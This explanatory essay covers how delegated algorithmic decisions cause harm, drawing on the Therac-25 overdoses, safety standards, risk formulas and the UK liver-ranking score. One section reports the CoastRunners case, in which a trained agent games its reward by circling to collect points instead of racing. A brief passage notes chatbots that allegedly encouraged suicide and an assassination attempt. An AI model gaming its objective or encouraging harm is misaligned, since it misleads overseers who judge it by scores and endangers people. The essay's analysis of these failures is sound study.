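# Emergent behaviour in delegated life-and-death decisions: which algorithmic failures cause real harm

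## What it means to hand a life-and-death decision to an algorithm

In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a rule for handling data, such as "if this condition holds, do one thing; otherwise, do another." In everyday use, the word now covers any large software system that takes in data and produces a decision. Such systems help make life-and-death decisions. They rank patients waiting for liver transplants, score the risk that a violent partner will attack again, steer and brake cars, and propose military targets. A *delegated decision* is one that an algorithm makes, or shapes so strongly that people rarely depart from its output.

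Software that decides who receives treatment, when a car brakes or where a weapon fires can behave in ways its makers did not foresee. The strangeness of an output is a poor guide to its harm, because a bizarre output is harmless if somebody notices and discards it, and a patient can lose a transplant because of a ranking that looks normal. The makers' surprise also does not settle who is to blame. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) call a failure accidental only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. They class as negligence the case of a car-plant robot that grabbed a worker instead of a part and crushed him, though they admit that such judgements are partly subjective.

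### Three degrees of delegation

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a ten-level scale, from a person working without help from the computer to a computer acting alone. Three broad levels are enough for life-and-death decisions.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the system only advises. Police in Spain use a program that scores the risk of further violence against a woman who has reported her partner, and officers decide what protection she gets. *Death by AI*, Tuovinen's survey of fatal incidents, lists the death of a woman whose risk the program reportedly misjudged.

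At the middle degree, the system acts unless a person objects. A car with driver assistance, for example, steers and brakes until the driver takes over. The right to object is less useful when there is little time to use it. At some levels of the ten-level scale, the person has only a short time to veto the action, and on a road that can be a few seconds.

At the highest degree, the system acts alone. The usual example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that was allegedly the first fully autonomous weapon to attack people, in Libya. In almost all the military incidents that Tuovinen found, a human operator decided to engage, and the Kargu-2 is only a possible exception.

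These degrees describe how a system is designed, but people can use it differently in practice. If officers accept nearly every score, the program makes the decisions, even if the manual assigns them to the officers. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, a driver who no longer steers must instead watch a machine and be ready to step in.

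### Two sources of emergent behaviour

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that no one wrote into its parts. It can come from learning or from interaction.

An engineer who wants a car to brake for pedestrians cannot define a pedestrian as an arrangement of pixels, so the engineer collects labelled images. A training procedure then adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs match the labels. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and its makers know it mainly through its results on the images they have tried.

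Components can interact to cause a failure even when none of them learns. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed on Mars in 1999. The accepted explanation, described by Nancy Leveson in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), is that the landing legs produced spurious signals, as expected, when they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted these signals as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

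After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two properties that make this kind of accident likely, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) restate in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time to step in. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever their owners do.

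Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's view too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also loosen the coupling, as they do in air traffic control by dividing the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. If Dulac and colleagues are right, emergence from interaction is to a fair extent a design choice, usually made to gain speed or efficiency.

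### Why fixed rules can still surprise

A program that follows fixed rules can still behave unpredictably, as control engineers found in the 1970s and 1980s with *adaptive* controllers. Unlike a thermostat, which reacts to temperature in one set way, an adaptive controller keeps estimating how the equipment responds and adjusts its own settings to match. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such controllers would run smoothly for a long time, oscillate wildly, and then settle down again, which engineers called "bursting".

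A toy example with invented numbers shows the cause. A machine's output is always twice its input plus one, and the controller has to estimate the two coefficients, 2 and 1, from the inputs and outputs it observes. For weeks the input stays at 1 and the output at 3, so the data determine only the sum of the coefficients. The pair 0.1 and 2.9 fits as well as 2 and 1, and small random disturbances can push the estimates from one pair to the other without any visible error. When the target then moves to 4, the right input is 1.5, but a controller that has drifted to 0.1 and 2.9 calculates an input of 11, and the output jumps to 23. This jump provides the varied data the controller had lacked, so it recovers good estimates and the output settles.

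Every step follows a fixed rule, but prediction would require exact knowledge of weeks of tiny disturbances, which nobody has. Tests before installation did not help either because, as Williams and Yampolskiy point out, bursting appears only when the controller runs the real plant. More elaborate controllers reduce the problem but introduce other confounding problems.

### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

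Computer engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In the standard account, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a *fault* is the cause of an error, an *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is the event in which the service stops being correct. A fault can exist for years before it causes an error, and many errors never lead to a failure.

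Suppose a program that scores domestic violence risk treats every blank answer as a "no". The line of code that does this is the fault. It has no effect until an officer leaves a question blank and the program stores a wrong value, which is an error. If the program then shows "low risk" for a woman in serious danger, that is a failure. The hazard is that she goes home without protection. Harm occurs only if her partner then attacks her.

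A *hazard* is a system state that leads to harm when the conditions around the system are bad enough. *Harm* is death, injury or serious loss to people. Leveson writes this as hazard + environmental conditions = accident. The definition excludes states that a system must be in to do its work. Aircraft have to fly, for example, so the hazard is two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation, not their being in the air.

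The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows how the second term of the sum can affect the outcome. It left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water across an undivided car deck and capsized, killing 193 people. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. According to the accident report, the *Herald*'s speed and the shallow water probably left the people on the car deck too little time to notice the open doors and close them.

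Researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. Leveson holds that a component that meets its specified requirements has not failed, however bad the result. Avižienis and colleagues also count a service as failed when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The wider definition is more useful for algorithms, because a program can carry out a bad specification perfectly. Failure here therefore means any output or action that departs from what the system was meant to do. The lander failed by this definition, although its software met its requirements.

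A reliable system can be unsafe. *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood, and a machine that often breaks down but always stops harmlessly is unreliable but safe. The two aims can conflict, as when designers must choose whether a system should stop safely or try to finish its task. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". If a risk score meets its specification in nearly every test, that therefore shows that it is reliable but not that it is safe.

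Weapons are a special case because they kill when they work as intended. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that autonomy makes weapons more dangerous mainly because the possible harm is larger, since the ways they fail are not new. A failure in a weapon also depends much less on surrounding conditions to cause a death than a failure in other systems does.

### The warning of 2018

*Franken-algorithms* (Smith, 2018), an essay by the journalist Andrew Smith in the British newspaper The Guardian, brought the worry about unpredictable software to a general audience in August 2018. It opened with the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, that March. It argues that software has entered a stage between "dumb" fixed programs, which a skilled coder can in principle inspect, and true artificial intelligence. Once a program learns from its surroundings, people no longer know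 for certain what its rules are or how it will behave towards other programs and people.

Smith drew on three main sources. Neil Johnson, a physicist who had studied stock markets, where the "flash crash" of 2010 had already caused alarm, argued that the behaviour of a large population of algorithms does not follow from the rules of each one. He also complained that programmers optimise for usual circumstances and never ask what the most extreme behaviour of the system could be. George Dyson, a historian of science, disputed the common beliefs that a deterministic system is predictable and that a predictable one is controllable. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, said engineers accept learned rules because they can write a program that learns to recognise a stop sign from examples, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises it without learning.

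Bursting supports Dyson's first point, and the Mars lander is a small example of Johnson's, but the essay offers little more than Johnson's own impressions for his further suggestion that self-rewriting algorithms were already at work on Facebook. The distinction between fixed and learning programs is also too sharp. The lander's software learned nothing, and a model whose makers stop training it before release is also fixed from then on. Its makers still don't know which inputs will make it go wrong. In *Unpredictable Code* (2018), a message sent to a mailing list on the day the essay appeared, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin judged the essay worth reading but found "not much new" in it. He had a point, since Avižienis and colleagues had predicted in 2004 that "emergent properties" would cause trouble as systems outgrew human understanding.

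The Guardian essay also contains the best argument against its own alarm, which is that a program's makers can correct a mistake in every copy so that it does not happen again, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But somebody must first notice the mistake and find its cause, which can be hard. In one case the essay describes, NASA experts examined a Toyota Camry's software for six months after a fatal crash and found no evidence that it had made the car accelerate. Two software specialists then spent 20 months on the code and, on Smith's account, proved that it had. The argument is weaker still when the behaviour comes from programs interacting, because there may be no single faulty program to correct, and the other programs may belong to other companies.

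### What the records of deaths contain

One crash or one market cannot show how algorithms kill in general. Tuovinen, a researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland, examined three public collections of incidents for a survey presented in November 2025 and published in April 2026. The AI Incident Database, which held about 1,000 incidents at the time, accepts submissions from the public. The AIAAIC Repository is similar but also includes cases that don't involve AI. The OECD's monitor uses AI to sort news articles. Tuovinen searched for words such as "death", "kill" and "suicide", and used the OECD's severity label, to find fatal and near-fatal cases. These fell into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents.

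Robots form by far the largest group, with over 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these are fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, and about 15 involve military uses. Many of the robots had no AI, since industrial robots usually run conventional programs and surgeons operate surgical robots by remote control. Most of the car crashes involved Teslas, but in many it is unclear whether the driver had switched on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance. The count also depends on how many cars each maker has on the road, so it can't be used to rank makers.

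The essential services group covers less visible delegated decisions, including the liver ranking, the domestic-violence score, a program that sets staffing in a care home, a suicide-prevention system for American veterans, and a gunshot detector linked to a police operation in which a teenager died. Several of these systems are meant to protect life, and the complaint is that, through inaccuracy or bias, they failed to protect it or endangered it. Tuovinen notes that the part AI played is not clear in all of them. The survey relies on one person's sorting of the cases and on databases as they stood in April 2025, and it is not presented as complete. Car crashes get into the news, but a patient's death after a poor ranking often leads to no incident report, so the small number of service cases may reflect underreporting more than low risk.

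A parallel search of academic work found 84 papers on AI, ethics and death. Those on self-driving cars gave much attention to dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit, but the incident reports mostly concern more ordinary questions of safety and liability.

Deaths connected with chatbots are a different problem, because the chatbot influenced a person who then acted, and nobody had delegated a life-and-death decision to it. The survey includes two suicides that people suspected a chatbot of driving, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot had encouraged him. In these cases the person had reportedly become emotionally attached to the software. Social media feeds that allegedly promoted dangerous or self-destructive behaviour are similar, and Tuovinen cautions that a handful of incidents cannot prove that the algorithms caused the deaths. Navigation apps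 are closer to delegation. Some people have died following their directions, and the software did choose the route, although drivers could refuse it, which they seldom do.

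## What turns an error into harm

In the 1980s, two radiation machines for treating cancer ran software with the same fault, a rare case of one error occurring in two different settings. On the older machine, the Therac-20, the fault blew fuses. On its successor, the Therac-25, it contributed to massive overdoses that killed two patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

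### One fault in two machines

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. A filter that evened out the X-ray beam absorbed most of it, so X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times that of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The basic hazard of such a machine is that the beam can run at X-ray strength while the turntable is in the wrong position.

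In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. For most of that time, editing the prescription changed the turntable's position but not the beam settings. A fast typist could therefore leave the turntable set for electrons and the beam set for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

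The patient was due to receive 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The radiation overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator, who was used to harmless pauses, pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. He died five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out only after this second overdose that the speed of editing was the trigger.

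At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing were triggering the same bug. The Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that monitored the beam and kept it from turning on when this happened. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for these checks in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all the older hardware protections.

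The shared bug explains two of the six known overdoses on the 11 Therac-25s. A counter that could go no higher than 255 caused the last one, at Yakima, Washington, in 1987. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, which made the program skip its check of the turntable, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment. Nobody can determine which software errors caused the other three. Leveson and Turner therefore warn against treating the removal of one bug as a cure, since "there will always be another bug". An interlock that responds to the beam itself can protect patients from undiscovered bugs if it is independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

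### Six conditions for a dangerous failure

The two machines differed mainly in the faulty software's power to turn on the beam, which it had in Tyler but not in Chicago. Delegating a decision to a program gives it similar power, even if it formally only advises.

The accidents at Tyler also met five other conditions. One was that the error went in the *harmful direction*, towards too much radiation. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, attributed to underdoses, and these mostly caused delays. However, too little radiation over a whole course of treatment could leave a tumour alive, so the harmful direction can depend on how long an error lasts.

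The error was effectively *silent* because, although the machine stopped and showed a message, the message looked like dozens of harmless ones and the dose reading was falsely low. Nobody had *time to intervene*, because the harm was done in less than a second, and nobody could *undo* it afterwards. The fault could also *repeat*, since every machine of the type ran the same code, and it harmed a second patient three weeks after the first.

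A failure can kill without meeting all six conditions, but it cannot injure anyone unless the system has some power to act and the error is in the harmful direction. Either silence or speed can be enough to prevent a rescue. A woman treated at Yakima in December 1985 developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff had weeks to react, but they continued her treatment because they did not recognise the burn as abnormal until it was too late. Repetition mainly determines how many people a failure affects, and irreversibility mainly determines how much each of them loses.

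*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list to rate the severity of failures in AI agents, meaning systems built on language models that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Its criteria are the scope of the possible harm, whether the harm is reversible, how much autonomy the agent had when it failed, and whether anyone could detect the failure before harm occurred. Autonomy corresponds to power to act, and scope to repetition. Detectability combines silence and speed, which shortens the list but hides a practical difference, because an alarm can alert people to a silent failure but does little about a beam that kills in under a second.

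Syed and colleagues' list includes nothing equivalent to the direction of an error. Leaving it out makes sense for a table of failures already chosen as harmful, but a hospital comparing two kinds of error in one program would need to consider direction. They describe their ratings as illustrative and not validated, and the ratings do look uneven. They rate an agent that sends spam to get more email replies as critical, but one that deletes files still in use as only high, although lost files may be harder to recover from. All 12 examples are in these top two grades, partly because Syed and colleagues assumed high-stakes settings.

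### Expected loss, term by term

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put several of these conditions into one formula:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

*E[Loss]* is the expected loss per decision, meaning the average over a very large number of decisions. *P(F)* is the probability that the system fails. *P(H|F,A)* is the probability of harm H, given a failure F in a system running at automation level A, where A is between 0 and 1. *E[S|H]* is the average severity of harm when it occurs, measured in money, deaths or another unit.

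If decisions that cause no harm have zero loss, the average loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. If only a failure can lead to harm, the probability of harm is the probability of failure times the probability that a failure leads to harm. The average loss is therefore the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm.

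Srivastava and Sah illustrate how errors become harm with an invented lender whose program fails on 3% of loan applications. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures go through, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. If human reviewers stop all but 15% of the failures, the expected loss falls to $225, even though the program still fails on 3% of applications.

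Spending on the middle term can therefore also improve safety. Srivastava and Sah claim that organisations spend too much on making models accurate and too little on controlling what happens after an error. Their formula shows how this imbalance could arise, but they present no spending data to confirm that it does.

The paper sets the automation level A at the highest of three scores, for how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect its failures. These scores correspond closely to power, lack of time and silence. One high score is enough to make A high. If an officer formally decides on every case but nobody would notice a faulty risk score for a year, A is close to 1. Oddly, improving any score except the worst leaves A unchanged.

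The severity term should include irreversibility. A formula for single decisions leaves out repetition, and multiplying by the number of decisions only partly corrects this, because expected loss doesn't reflect whether deaths happen together. Ten deaths spread over a year and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 deaths on one day have the same expected loss, but a hospital could cope only with the ten spread over a year. Whether deaths happen together matters most when one flaw makes many supposedly separate systems fail at once.

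### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula counts no harm from a system that works correctly. This is plainly false for weapons. It is also doubtful for a transplant ranking, because some patients die waiting even under a faultless ranking when there are too few organs. The remedy is to add the harm from correct decisions:

P(H) = P(F) × P(H|F,A) + P(no F) × P(H|no F,A)

Correct decisions can cause a large share of the harm because they are so common. Suppose that 3% of decisions are failures and 85% of those cause harm, as in the lending example, while 1% of correct decisions cause harm. Failures then harm 2.55% of people and correct decisions harm 0.97%, which is more than a quarter of all those harmed. Some of the harm from correct decisions counts as harm from failures under the wider definition of failure, which includes faithfully following a bad specification.

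To make the middle term measurable, Srivastava and Sah also assume that a failed output always causes harm once the system acts on it. The probability of harm after a failure then equals the probability that the failure gets through, which engineers can estimate from how fast a kill switch works or how often reviewers catch errors. But they say that harm is certain given "harmful execution", which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A failure can also get through without causing harm. The sister ship of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* arrived safely with its bow doors open, and a patient whom a program wrongly sends home may recover anyway.

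Assuming that every missed error causes harm gives a cautious estimate for a single system but can mislead when someone compares two. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of errors in both a film recommender and a dosing program. Under this assumption, an error has a 20% chance of causing harm in either system, even if a wrong film almost never hurts anyone and a wrong dose often does. It is better to estimate the probability that someone acts on an error separately from the probability that the action causes harm.

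The most serious problem is that P(F), the probability of failure, is estimated from a single disaster. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes through a software error. Srivastava and Sah set that loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where $500 million is the estimated maximum exposure, and conclude that each software release had a probability of failure of about 0.98. But the formula requires the average loss over all releases, including the uneventful ones, and $440 million is the loss from one day when a failure did happen. The same method would make almost any accident look nearly certain. If the firm had made 500 similar releases and only one had gone wrong, the estimate should be nearer 0.002.

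The mistake affects their two proposed remedies differently. They estimate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, by lowering the middle term from 0.9 to an assumed 0.15, and this percentage doesn't depend on P(F). But their 90% reduction from better testing comes from lowering P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1, so it has no basis if 0.98 is wrong.

Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and Sah say they would need data from tests with known error rates or records of failures that somebody caught before the system acted on them. The blown fuses in Chicago were such records. They showed that the software was failing, and roughly how often, years before anyone connected them with a danger to patients.

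Srivastava and Sah also assume that P(F) does not depend on the automation level, but acknowledge that this may not hold. A firm might test a fully automatic system more carefully than one with a human reviewer, or it might trust the automation and test less, as they suspect happened at Knight Capital.

### How safety standards sort failures

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants faced the same questions long before AI agents existed. Their main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in many industries. A typical system has a sensor, a computer and a device that acts, such as a valve that closes when pressure is too high.

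The standard sorts the failures of such a system by direction and by whether anyone finds out. According to Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a dangerous failure is one that could leave the protection in a hazardous state or unable to work, and a failure counts as detected if diagnostic tests or normal operation reveal it. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* quotes the standard's description of a safe failure as one that causes "spurious operation of the safety function", such as a shutdown that nobody needed. Applied to the pressure valve, the four classes look like this:

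| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Safe, detected | A sensor fault closes the valve and triggers a fault message |
| Safe, undetected | A worn part makes an unneeded shutdown more likely, and no test reveals it |
| Dangerous, detected | The valve can no longer close, and a self-test reports this |
| Dangerous, undetected | The valve can no longer close, and everything looks normal |

Whether a component's failure is dangerous depends on where the component is installed. A technical report quoted in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, under *Random Failure*, says that components on their own have only failure modes, which become dangerous, safe or spurious once the components are part of a safety system. For example, a valve stuck shut is safe if it controls fuel to a burner but dangerous if it controls cooling water.

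Dangerous undetected failures cause the most trouble, and engineers estimate their effect with a simple formula. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group, derives it for a device that fails at random at a constant rate λ and that technicians test at intervals of length T. Just after a test, the probability that the device has failed is zero. It then rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

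average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, often written λDU, and a *demand* is an occasion when the plant needs the protection. Suppose a valve has one such failure per million hours on average and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The result is 0.0044, so the valve would fail to close on about one demand in 228. Testing the same valve monthly would reduce this to about one in 2,700.

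A second valve helps less if technicians test both valves on the same day than if they test them at different times, because both are then most likely to be out of order at the same time, just before the next test. If each valve is unavailable 0.44% of the time, same-day testing gives an average probability of (λT)²/3 that both are unavailable, or about one demand in 39,000. Simply squaring 0.44% gives one in 52,000, which understates the risk. Even the higher estimate assumes that nothing makes the two fail together.

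These figures are approximate. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates for similar equipment can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. For the single valve, that means anywhere from one failure in about 680 demands to one in 76. The standard grades protections by their probability of failure, and this range spans two adjacent grades.

Another common measure, the *safe failure fraction*, is the share of random hardware failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected. This fraction can rise without making anybody safer. Suppose a device has 60 safe failures, 30 dangerous detected ones and 10 dangerous undetected ones over some period, which gives a fraction of 90%. If a redesign adds 100 unneeded shutdowns, which count as safe failures, the fraction rises to 95%, although there are still 10 dangerous undetected failures.

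This arithmetic does not suit software well. A worn valve fails at random, but a bug causes a failure every time the right conditions occur, and only a change to the design removes it. Rausand calls such failures systematic. At Tyler, fast editing triggered the failure. The operator had become faster with experience, so the machine became more dangerous without any change to its code, and a constant failure rate cannot represent that increase.

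AECL nevertheless relied on precise-looking numbers. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded remaining software errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault, but it replaced a switch it suspected and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. Leveson and Turner quote a physicist at Yakima who wrote that this claim was part of the reason the hospital did not believe its first burned patient had received an overdose.

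The testing formula is still useful for algorithms. If a silent fault can enter a program at any time, perhaps through an update, and a hospital audits the program once a year, the fault will run for about six months on average before anyone finds it. With monthly audits, it will run for about two weeks. These averages assume that the audit can reveal the fault. A faulty program that ranks patients all day will harm many of them in either period.

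Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers assume that a malfunction has happened instead of estimating how often software fails. They then grade the situation in three ways. *Severity* ranges from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, measures how easily the driver or others on the road could avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than about nine in ten could.

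Together the grades determine how strict the development process must be, from ordinary quality control up through levels A to D. If none of the grades is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, with 7 giving level A and 10 giving level D. Suppose a steering assistant could suddenly swerve out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could be fatal (S3), cars spend much of their time on motorways (E4), and few drivers could react in time (C3), so the result is level D. If the designers argue that most drivers will be holding the wheel and can easily correct the swerve (C1), the result drops to level B.

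That argument assumes that drivers pay attention, but people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention. ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, so a camera system that works as built but does not recognise a pedestrian falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

### A triage program in numbers

Suppose that a program sorts 100,000 patients who contact a hospital into urgent and routine cases. All the figures here are invented.

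| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Patients sorted | 100,000 |
| Truly urgent (2%) | 2,000 |
| Urgent but marked routine (10% of those) | 200 |
| Still missed after staff catch 80% | 40 |
| Gravely harmed (a quarter of those) | 10 |

In the formula, P(F) is 200 in 100,000, or 0.002. The middle term is the probability that the staff also miss the error (0.2) times the probability that the resulting delay harms the patient (0.25), which gives 0.05. If every patient whose error the staff missed came to harm, as Srivastava and Sah's assumption implies, the estimate would be 40 people instead of 10.

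The program also marks 5% of the 98,000 routine patients as urgent, which makes 4,900 needless escalations. These account for 96% of its 5,100 errors. A developer could therefore halve the number of errors by removing 2,550 needless escalations and still spare none of the ten. Overall accuracy, 94.9% here, is a very poor measure of how many people the program harms.

Needless escalations are safe failures in the sense of IEC 61508, but only while their consequences stay minor. If each takes a nurse ten minutes, the total is more than 800 hours. In a quiet clinic, this only uses up staff time. In a full emergency department, it makes urgent patients wait longer. Escalation can also lead to scans, drugs or procedures that carry their own risks. If one in 490 needless escalations ended in grave harm, they would hurt as many people as the missed cases do.

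False alarms can also wear down the staff's attention. Of the 6,700 patients the program marks as urgent, only 1,800, or 27%, are. The Tyler operator had seen so many harmless malfunctions that she restarted the machine after a lethal one. Nurses who find that most alarms are false may likewise check less carefully. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, the number of people gravely harmed would double to 20.

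This limits how far the hospital can protect patients by making the program more cautious. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for "urgent", so that the program misses only 100 urgent patients but needlessly escalates 9,800 others. If the staff still catch 80% of the misses, the number of patients gravely harmed falls from ten to five. If the extra work reduces their catch rate to 60%, they miss 40 patients and ten are gravely harmed, as before.

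## Wrong objectives and unintended learned behaviour

A program can follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm if the instructions describe the wrong goal. Designers often cannot measure what they want, such as a well-driven race or a long life after surgery, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A good proxy usually rises and falls with the real goal, but the program pursues the proxy even when the two diverge.

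### The boat that never finished

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI described a harmless example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Their colleagues had trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and the training procedure makes those that earn more reward more likely. Human players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used those points as the reward.

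The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

Only one of the six conditions for harm, repetition, was present. The program had no power over anything outside the game, so its error could not hurt anyone. Anyone watching could see the burning boat, and the researchers could stop the program at any time and start again. But a person who saw only the points would have concluded that the program played better than people. Doctors who receive a ranked list of patients are in much the same position.

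### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were waiting for a liver in the UK, according to the *Liver Transplantation Report* from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public agency that runs organ donation there. Until 2018, the agency offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients, mainly by need. Since 20 March 2018, a national scheme has ranked patients across the country for most livers from donors who died through loss of brain function. Each liver is offered to the patient at the top of the list, then to the next if that patient or the doctors decline it.

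Transplant centres still decide who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. Based on counts in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, these livers were used in about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

The national ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score:

score = predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival without a transplant

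"Five-year survival" here means the expected number of days alive out of the next five years, so it cannot exceed about 1,826 days. One statistical model predicts survival after a transplant and another predicts it on the waiting list. Together they use 7 facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

The waiting-list prediction is the harder one, as NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), explains. Doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients, who then dropped out of the waiting-list data just when their risk of death was high. A model that ignored this would make waiting look safer than it is, so the statisticians used weights to correct for the missing patients. They also had little data beyond two years, by which time most patients have received a transplant, died or left the list, so much of the five-year prediction is extrapolation.

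### What a five-year horizon hides

Suppose that two patients could both use the same liver. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each lifetime is certain.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| True gain | 32 | 11 |
| Years with a transplant that the score counts | 5 | 5 |
| Gain according to the score | 2 | 4 |

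The liver goes to the older patient, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years. Extending the horizon to ten years would not change this, because the calculated gain would be 7 years for the younger patient and 9 for the older. The younger patient moves ahead only when the horizon passes 14 years, and few models could draw on follow-up that long without relying on patients operated on under older methods.

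The developers chose a five-year cap because they had the data for it. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would understate the benefit to younger patients. They argue that public explanations of such systems focus on the inputs, when the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

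PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, makes the same objection and quotes a 2024 modelling study. The researchers took the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, filled in the remaining variables with synthetic data, and calculated their scores. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British measure of liver disease, which had a median of 56 in both groups. Yet the median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

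Almost all of the difference came from the waiting-list model. It predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger, while predicted survival with a transplant was nearly identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. Narayanan and colleagues had pointed out this effect of the cap. Most people survive five years after the operation, so predicted survival with a transplant hardly varies between patients. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how soon each would die without a liver, although the scheme's main selling point had been that it would also weigh the benefit after the operation.

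Some of the gap between older and younger patients on the waiting list may reflect a real difference, because older people can be frailer at the same blood values. The Edinburgh study doesn't show how much, since it examined the model's predictions, not patients' outcomes. It found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high.

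A stronger claim appeared in the Financial Times in 2023, where Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. So the scheme puts younger patients at a disadvantage but does not exclude them. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

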